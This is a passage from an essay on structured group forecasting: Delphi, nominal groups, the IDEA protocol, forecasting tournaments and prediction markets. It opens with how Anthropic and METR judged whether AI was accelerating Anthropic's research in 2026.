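If nobody in a random sample of 60 answered 50% or more, the 17% limit would fall to about 5%. The larger sample would improve accuracy much less. At an error correlation of 0.2, going from 16 staff to 60 raises the effective number of judges from 4.0 to 4.7. Adding one equally able and properly weighted outsider to the original 16 instead raises it to 5.0.

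The company could also ask smaller questions whose answers it can check when the three months are up, such as whether the model will have finished a vague, week-long project without help. After a few rounds, it would know whose forecasts to trust. All of this takes little work, most of it in writing the questions.

### A new threshold in August

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses an updated threshold, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out from the company's safety policy. Anthropic now meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. This covers METR's objection in the spring that AI could speed up progress dramatically without fully replacing anyone, for example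 if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, substantial numbers of engineers had begun to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic had also introduced a test of whether a model can find the cause of real problems that the company had already solved. Its strongest internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought that a score of 85% would indicate a model able to stand in for its research staff. Problems with known answers are better evidence than a poll, but the 85% threshold is a judgment, as the 0.6 threshold was. When Opus 4.6 passed 0.6, the company turned to other evidence. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to keep changing or working around thresholds whenever a model crosses one and seems harmless, and thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher.

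In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

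Anthropic's sentence matched its best guess, but as in February, it was more definite than the evidence behind it and left out uncertainty that was cause for concern. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but they show how this can happen without a false statement. A yes-or-no threshold encourages people to report which side they are on and leave out how close they are to the line.

### The November verdicts

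In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called the early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic describes a doubled pace as a possible early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived.

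On the same day, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. The estimate came from 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 interviews. One part of it uses a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

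"About twice" was therefore a group judgment too. Most of the METR team held it, some did not, and METR wrote that 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. Readers could see both the range and the disagreement within the team, which "none of the participants" did not show.

METR also considered informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Employees voted with emoji reactions, which usually let people see earlier votes, so the first few voters may have influenced the rest. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

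The 12 is less absurd than it looks beside a doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers must work for models to improve twice as fast. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. Growth in computing power had not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, labor must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last, and stressed that the number was very uncertain.

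Cotra concluded from the published report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic had said in the filings for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Either expected progress or observed capabilities can meet the threshold under its policy, so the company could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting METR's view of the July models. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 staff to rule out a different version of the danger. It is not public how the company reached its forecast or whether anyone inside disagreed.

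Another judgment Anthropic made in February looks worse in hindsight than the survey does. The company's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that progress had been steady for about a year. METR later dated the start of the faster period to October 2025. In February Anthropic had only a few months of data after that date, and a one-time jump would have looked much the same as a lasting speedup. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the speedup at first.

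### How far outsiders can check

In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. It didn't veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. The veto still applied in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report from the text alone.

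For the November work METR had much more access, and Anthropic could change the text only by redacting it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Anyone could judge METR's objection in May by reading the words "we don't expect to see", but in November readers had to take METR's word on the most important points. METR acknowledged that readers were relying on its judgment more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

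His agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, since both had studied the same data. Some of METR's staff also come from the same circles as Anthropic's, so the two organizations' errors are probably correlated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. An evaluator with different training might have suspected the acceleration sooner, or might have misread the data.

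METR's most useful work in the spring, such as counting the answers and reading the questions as a respondent would, needed no special insight. It began that review on March 6, after Anthropic had published its conclusion. If METR had seen the survey before the staff did, it could have asked Anthropic to use a neutral heading and let respondents enter any percentage, and Anthropic would have had a result worth reporting.

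## The Delphi method and nominal groups

When Anthropic followed up its February survey, it wrote only to the five people whose answers implied more risk. The Delphi method instead gives every participant the same summary of the first answers and the same chance to revise. It is one of several procedures that let colleagues learn from one another while keeping their judgments partly separate. Researchers have compared these procedures with ordinary meetings since the 1960s, and the results mostly favor the procedures, though the gains are small.

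### Seven experts and the atomic bomb

The Delphi method comes from RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their anonymous first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several more questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360.

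The report stayed secret for ten years before Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the experiment publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They wrote that the method was meant to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The experts' answers did converge, with the highest falling from 100 times the lowest at first to about twice the lowest at the end. Nobody can say whether the final answers were more accurate, so the case for Delphi depends on experiments with questions whose answers researchers could check.

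### The steps of a Delphi run

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend a panel of five to 20 people with different kinds of knowledge. A facilitator takes them through six steps, each guarding against a particular failure.

1. The facilitator sends everyone the same precise question. Otherwise people may answer different questions, as Anthropic concluded some of its staff had done.
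2. Each panelist privately returns an estimate and the reasons for it. Nobody has seen an earlier answer, so no cascade can start.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median, the quartiles (which mark off the middle half of the answers) and the reasons, all without names. A fact that one person held now reaches everybody, and nobody can defer to a reason because the director wrote it.
4. Each panelist privately gives a second estimate and explains any change. People can change their minds without losing face, or keep their answer without seeming difficult.
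5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers are stable. Two camps that have stopped moving are also a result, and pressing them to agree would only hide it.
6. The facilitator takes the median of the last answers. Everyone counts equally, however much they wrote, and one wild estimate can't drag the result away.

In the classical version of Delphi, the first round is open, and panelists propose the issues that later rounds will cover. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes another early version, with four questionnaires, in which only people whose answers fell outside the middle half had to defend or reconsider them. Rowe and Wright tentatively prefer to ask everyone to explain their estimates, since two people can give the same number for different reasons.

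They also think three rounds are usually enough. In one experiment accuracy improved up to the fourth round, and in another it improved up to the third and then declined. Panelists also drop out as the rounds go on. Giving better judges more weight would make sense if the facilitator could identify them, but people's ratings of their own expertise have been an unreliable guide.

### Nominal groups and the IDEA protocol

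Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven set out the nominal group technique in 1971. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) explain that it was meant to keep the direct contact of a meeting while reducing common problems such as haste, silence and the influence of forceful people. The group is called "nominal" because its members sit in the same room but work separately for much of the meeting.

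1. Everyone writes down ideas in silence, so the first speaker can't set the direction for the rest.
2. Each person in turn reads out one idea, and the facilitator lists it where all can see, until nobody has any left. Talkative members get no more turns than quiet ones, and facts that only one person knows are more likely to come up.
3. The group goes through the list to clarify what each idea means. It does not yet argue for a winner, so nobody has to defend a position they have taken in public.
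4. Everyone votes or ranks the ideas privately, and the facilitator adds up the votes. Nobody pays a social price for an unpopular choice.

The nominal group technique suits a question such as "What could we do if the company refuses us access?", where the group needs options before it can choose. For numerical questions, researchers use a simpler form called estimate-talk-estimate. Members write down private estimates, discuss them freely, then privately estimate again. The median of the second set is the group's answer.

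The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds some features of Delphi. Experts first study the question alone and give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. Asking for the extremes first helps because people who start from a middle value tend not to move far enough from it. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names. The group then compares evidence and finds out whether members have read the question differently, after which each person privately gives a second set of numbers.

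The protocol also works for priorities that nobody can check against outcomes. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes a panel whose members proposed emerging issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. To avoid peer pressure, the organizers kept the scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus. An AI safety funder could rank research areas in the same way. The results would show where people still disagree, but they would not be evidence that the ranking is right.

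### How accurate the procedures are

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the results of the published experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical groups in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than interacting groups, whose members talk freely and give one joint answer, in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright write in the abstract that they found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

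The evidence for Delphi is weaker than the score of 12 to 2 suggests. Only five of the 12 studies reported a statistically significant gain, and two of those five may have analyzed the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better more often than not, or only in some conditions. In one of them, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on others. An organization of machine-learning researchers could therefore get good Delphi forecasts of how models will perform next year and bad ones of whether a bill will pass.

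Graefe and Armstrong ran one of the few direct comparisons of several procedures. They assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each procedure, and asked them ten questions whose answers were percentages. In one, students learned that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000.

| Procedure | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi, two rounds | 5.6 |
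| Nominal group (estimate-talk-estimate) | 5.9 |
| Prediction market | 7.1 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.2 |

The differences between the four procedures could easily be due to chance. Only Delphi did significantly better than the average of members' first estimates. Markets were disappointing here, although Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran, in *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems*, found small markets more accurate than discussion groups.

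Students in the nominal groups gave their procedure the best ratings on almost everything, including satisfaction and cooperation. Those in ordinary meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers. Since nominal groups were nearly as accurate as Delphi, a small nonprofit whose staff must carry out the decision together could reasonably choose nominal groups. Studies that compare the two procedures directly have mixed results, and most find no clear difference. However, the students had no boss in the room. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse when there is a hierarchy, and the talking stage of a nominal group probably would too.

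Tests of the IDEA protocol have used harder questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people to forecast 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The participants worked remotely in eight groups, and 58 finished both rounds. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate and two became slightly less so. The groups also became more realistic about their uncertainty. Ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

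In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people in five groups to estimate the probability that each of 25 published findings from the social and behavioral sciences would replicate. The average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the findings. After discussion, 254 individual estimates improved, 121 got worse and 250 did not change. Participants who gave a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate.

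Neither IDEA test had a comparison group that answered twice without discussion. In Navajas's auditorium experiment, doing this barely helped. But Rowe and Wright cite studies in which panelists who re-estimated with no feedback did at least as well as those who saw the others' medians. Some of the gain may therefore come from people reconsidering their answers, which doesn't require a group.

### Criticisms of the evidence

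The most damaging criticism of Delphi came from RAND, where the method was developed. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright grant that many of the experiments were poor. They complain that researchers have tested simplified versions of the method, using students instead of experts and showing participants the group's median answer without the reasons behind it. This is fair, but it also applies to many of the studies that favor Delphi.

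Most experiments also used questions of fact. A typical question in the RAND experiments was how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, which is quite different from asking when AI will automate research. A few tests used real forecasts. In an early study by Campbell, graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and the groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on two. The reef forecasts were also about future events. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which Delphi did as well as prediction markets. However, a 1975 study found that Delphi did better than discussion on almanac questions but worse on forecasts.

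These studies can support using Delphi for questions with dates and numbers. They offer little evidence on a strategic choice such as whether to work with an AI company at all. Rowe and Wright add that real colleagues care about the result and know one another's strengths, so free discussion may help them more than it helps laboratory groups. They call this conjecture and still recommend Delphi.

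### Who is on the panel, and who can recognize whom

The organizer of a Delphi run decides whom to ask, how to word the question and which reasons to pass on. Each choice can determine the result. For example, Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 American survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings.

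An organizer can limit this influence by letting panelists comment on the question first, sharing every reason they give, and publishing how many people were invited and how many answered. Inviting people without the usual credentials also helps. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate people were not among those their peers had recommended.

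When a Delphi panel consists only of staff, the larger problem is the errors they share. Three rounds of questionnaires won't remove a shared error unless someone on the panel knows something that exposes it. Delphi makes it easy to include outsiders, because they don't have to attend a meeting or defend their views to a room of people who know one another.

Anonymity is also hard to preserve in an office of twelve. If a reason mentions export controls, everyone may know it came from the one person who works on them, and colleagues will probably recognize the director's writing from past memos. A facilitator from another organization can rewrite the reasons in a uniform style and show each writer the new version before sending it out. Reasons that only one person could have given will still identify that person, and some of the benefit of anonymity will be lost.

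Weak anonymity does little harm to the first round of a Delphi exercise, because panelists write their estimates before they see anyone else's. It can distort the second round, when a junior researcher may guess which estimate is the director's and move toward it. The director could help by leaving their own estimate out of the feedback and adding it at the end, unless the staff already know it.

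### The pull of the median

The remaining criticism is that panelists converge because they see where the middle is, and the facilitator mistakes this for agreement about the evidence. The best evidence for this is in Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969), which reports RAND's own experiments, conducted mostly with students. Across 220 questions, the median changed between the first and second rounds on 140, moving closer to the truth on 89 (64%) and further away on 51. But the answers converged much more than they improved. How far panelists moved depended mainly on their distance from the median, and much less on their distance from the true answer.

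This kind of drift has a limited effect on the group's answer, since the median doesn't change if everyone moves toward it and nobody crosses it. But it can make the group underestimate its own uncertainty, because a range of 50 to 5,000 can shrink to 167 to 360 without anyone having learned anything.

For the median to improve, some panelists' estimates must cross it toward the true answer. Dalkey found that panelists who kept their first answers had been more accurate to begin with than those who changed them, and Rowe and Wright found something similar in 1996. This pattern, in which the people nearer the truth revise least, helps the group's estimate under Pilgrim and Becker's formula.

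Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment also tested what feedback the facilitator should send. Some panelists saw only averages, some saw only reasons, and some saw nothing and estimated again. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least, but only their changes tended to be toward the truth. Dalkey had found no benefit from sharing reasons, but his students were guessing at almanac facts and may not have had good reasons to give. Colleagues who have worked with different companies should have more to tell one another.

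### A run for twelve people

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator with twelve staff is considering an AI company's offer of early access to its next model. The offer mentions two weeks, but the director wants to know how many days the team will actually get before release. The answer will be known within a few months. Someone from another nonprofit acts as facilitator so that all twelve staff can give estimates.

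On Monday everyone sends in a number and their reasons. The median is 14 days, and the middle half of the answers runs from 11 to 20.5. On Wednesday the facilitator sends out those figures with a list of reasons:

- The offer promises two weeks.
- Another evaluator had only five days with the company's last model.
- The company has told customers to expect the new model earlier than planned.
- The company has increased its budget for outside testing.

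Most people had thought only of the first. On Friday they estimate again, and anyone who changes their number must say whether a reason on the list changed their mind or they wanted to be closer to the others.

| Panelist | Monday | Friday | Explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | Other evaluator's five days |
| 5 | 14 | 9 | Other evaluator's five days |
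| 6 | 14 | 10 | Earlier release |
| 7 | 14 | 14 | |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | Closer to the others |
| 9 | 20 | 15 | Closer to the others |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | Other evaluator's five days |
| 11 | 21 | 14 | Closer to the others |
| 12 | 30 | 20 | Closer to the others |

The median has fallen from 14 to 10, and the range is much narrower. To see what caused each change, the facilitator recalculates the median and range twice, first using the Monday numbers of the people who moved only to be closer to the others, then instead using the Monday numbers of the people who gave a new reason.

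| Answers used | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14 | 11 to 20.5 |
| Friday | 10 | 9.5 to 14 |
| Friday, keeping only changes that followed a new reason | 10 | 9.5 to 17.5 |
| Friday, keeping only changes toward the others | 14 | 11 to 14.5 |

The median fell entirely because of the new reasons. The wish to be closer to the others did not change the median, but it produced most of the apparent agreement. The director should therefore plan on about ten days and treat 9.5 to 17.5 as the spread of opinion. If staff had changed their estimates only to be closer to the others, they would have seemed nearly unanimous about 14 days, with no more evidence than they had on Monday.

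Three of the four people who changed their minds for a reason did so because of the same fact, the other evaluator's five days. If that turns out to be a rumor and those three go back to their first numbers, the median returns to 14. So the facilitator should call the other evaluator before anyone relies on the median of ten. A third round makes sense if the call turns up something new. Otherwise the run can stop, since every reason has been answered.

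The check depends on people knowing why they changed their minds and admitting it. Panelist 9 may be embarrassed to write "I wanted to be closer to the others" and pick a respectable reason from the list instead. Splitting the feedback is more reliable. The facilitator sends the reasons on Wednesday without any numbers, listing each reason once so that nobody can count its supporters. People estimate again, and only then see the median and quartiles and get a last chance to revise. The median can't have caused any change they made before seeing it. This adds one email and perhaps ten minutes of work per person.

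Suppose the company gives the evaluator eight days. Monday's median was then off by six days and Friday's by two. Monday's median is also the answer a statistical group would have given, so we can use every Delphi run to test whether exchanging reasons improved on simple averaging. We can't do this with an ordinary meeting, which leaves no record of what people estimated before the discussion.

One success is weak evidence that the second round helps, and an organization would need a long record to find out. If feedback improved two-thirds of the medians it moved, slightly better than Dalkey's 64%, then 20 questions with moved medians would give only about a 30% chance of a result that ruled out luck by the usual 5% standard. Getting about an 80% chance would take roughly 55 such questions, or about 85 runs, since some medians won't move. That is too many for one small nonprofit, but several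 could manage it by pooling their results.

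## Forecasting teams, markets and organized disagreement about AI risk

One small nonprofit would need about 85 Delphi runs to learn whether exchanging reasons improves its forecasts. Researchers have tested discussion with thousands of volunteers forecasting the same world events, and it improved their forecasts. Later projects tried similar methods to bring people's views on AI risk closer together, and mostly failed.

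### Two years of scored forecasts

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its volunteers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

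The volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts until they closed. In the first year the researchers randomly assigned some people to work alone, some to work alone while seeing the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, and some to teams of up to 25 that discussed the questions on a website. Another group traded in prediction markets. Some volunteers also took about 45 minutes of training in methods such as starting from how often similar events have happened.

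The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Lower is better. In the first year, team members were more accurate than people who could see the crowd's forecasts, who were more accurate than people working alone. These are the second year's scores, by when people made their forecasts:

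| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams of "superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 64% probability would score 0.26, and one who always gave it 72% would score 0.16. Team members also revised their forecasts slightly more often, but that did not explain their advantage.

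This experiment is the strongest evidence for deliberation, because the researchers assigned people at random, the questions were about real future events, and the teams had months to exchange reasons. It doesn't quite show that talking beats averaging, though, because the researchers compared individuals' scores, and team members could have improved just by moving toward their team's average. Mellers and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists", but the argument for independence is about the average of separate forecasts.

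The people who could see the crowd's forecasts are therefore the most useful comparison. They could have copied the crowd's average, but team members still did better than them. Unless most people who saw the crowd's forecasts ignored them, the teams must have gained something from the reasons as well as the numbers.

The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, whom the researchers put into five teams of 12. If luck had produced their first-year scores, they should have slipped back toward the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they didn't, two years in a row. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. The researchers had no group of equally good forecasters working alone, so it is unclear how much of the superforecasters'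 advantage came from working together.

Teams could also be more confident in a wrong answer. One question asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged 1.44 and untrained people working alone averaged 1.31, which correspond to giving the event probabilities of about 15% and 19%. This was only one question, but the error is relevant to AI safety organizations because they worry mainly about rare disasters.

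### What the teams had that strategy meetings lack

Team members received extra training in holding to high standards of evidence, explaining forecasts to others and criticizing them constructively. The experiment therefore tested discussion combined with instruction in how to discuss. Members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2), and people who care more may both comment more and forecast better.

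Leaderboards showed each forecaster's own score and the scores of the best forecasters in the same condition. Team members also saw their team's score, which the researchers calculated as a median "to encourage harmony". The project paid everyone the same regardless of accuracy, so people competed for status. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the tournament and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

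Feedback corrects mistakes that discussion might not. When volunteer forecasters said soon after a question opened that they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time. A forecaster who is penalized for this several times will probably stop saying 100%. A director who was certain in 2024 that working with an AI company would make the company safer has had no such feedback, whether or not the director was right.

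The researchers behind the tournament expected this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts about the end of humanity, because feedback is slow and there are few good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome. Most strategic questions at an AI safety organization have both problems. An organization also might make only five large decisions in a year, while the average volunteer in the tournament answered 65 questions in its second year.

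### Prediction markets instead of meetings

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If a $1 contract costs 60 cents, the market's forecast is 60%. Sunstein prefers markets to meetings because they reward people for revealing what they privately know. Traders make money if their information is right, whereas raising the same information as an objection in a meeting risks the group's disapproval.

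Robin Hanson's *Talking Versus Trading*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a direct comparison of group discussion and market trading. Researchers asked 24 groups of four people to forecast how popular five cell phone designs would be in a survey. Half the groups talked and agreed on a forecast. In the other half, members took turns trading with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. The standard deviation of forecasts across groups was 3.2% for the trading groups and 7.9% for the talking groups.

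That figure measures how much the groups differed from one another, not how far they were from the survey's result. If the survey had put a design at 40%, twelve trading groups that all said about 25% would still have looked consistent. The prizes may also have caused some of the difference. A commenter pointed out that talking groups competed against eleven others, while traders competed against three people, and a contest with more rivals can reward bolder guesses. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, which did measure error, markets were about as accurate as ordinary meetings.

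Hanson expected discussion groups to do even worse when their members want different conclusions. The hidden-profile experiments described earlier support him, since markets beat discussion in those experiments only when members had conflicts of interest.

Markets also work best with many traders. The Good Judgment Project put 375 people in each of its second-year markets, but a nonprofit might have twelve. An automated market maker means that nobody has to wait for a colleague to take the other side, but somebody has to pay for it. In a common design, a trader who moves the price from p to q earns

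b × ln(q/p) if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't

where b sets the stakes and the second amount is a loss if the trader raised the price. Starting from 50%, the most the organization can lose is about 0.69b, so a budget of $100 for a question allows a b of about 144. Suppose Ben knows something that makes him think the right price is 60%. His expected profit from trading is then about $3. If he knew enough to say 80%, it would be about $28. The strongest private information earns a decent reward, but small pieces of evidence, which an organization most needs to pool, are hardly worth the time it takes to log in.

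In a small office's prediction market, colleagues can also guess who made a trade, and staff can influence some of the outcomes they bet on. An engineer who has bet that a project will finish late, for example, stands to gain by delaying it. Questions that take years to resolve are harder still, because few people will tie up money until 2035 to correct a price. And a price doesn't come with reasons, so nobody can check the reasoning behind it for mistakes such as a misread graph.

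### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, tried to combine discussion with incentives on questions that won't be resolved for decades. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and, because nobody could check forecasts for 2100, for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

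| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they are less likely to get embarrassing feedback. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were, as people might if they mostly talk to those who agree with them.

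Participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The discussion took place in written threads, and one participant, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, remembered waiting more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were also not a neutral sample, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

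The numbers may be less reliable than they look. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably much less sensitive to wording, but the institute did not test this.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger argued that writing down numerical forecasts is still useful because people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state the belief they are starting from.

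### How the short-term forecasts turned out

In September 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities they had given in 2022 to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
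|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes had much the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. A fair reading therefore treats them as closer to one test, which favors the experts' view of AI by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would count much the same evidence four times.

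Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts tended to expect more technical change, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. For example, they forecast that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The typical individual in either group did worse than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals by about one standard deviation.

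People who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about humanity's long-term future as people who did badly. So short-term accuracy couldn't be used to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust, and the experts' better guesses about AI benchmarks don't show that their 3% estimate is closer to the truth than 0.38%.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried researchers

The tournament may have failed because participants had too little time to consider each other's arguments. Scott Alexander suggested in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* that many of them had hardly encountered the case for AI risk before. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the project the following year.

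For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group came mostly through Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. Moderators stepped in when discussion became combative.

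At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, and only one mentioned a point about evidence that might have come from the discussions.

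The two sides did agree about some things that people often assume divide them:

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans on over 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

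The skeptics and the concerned participants mainly disagreed about speed. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behavior.

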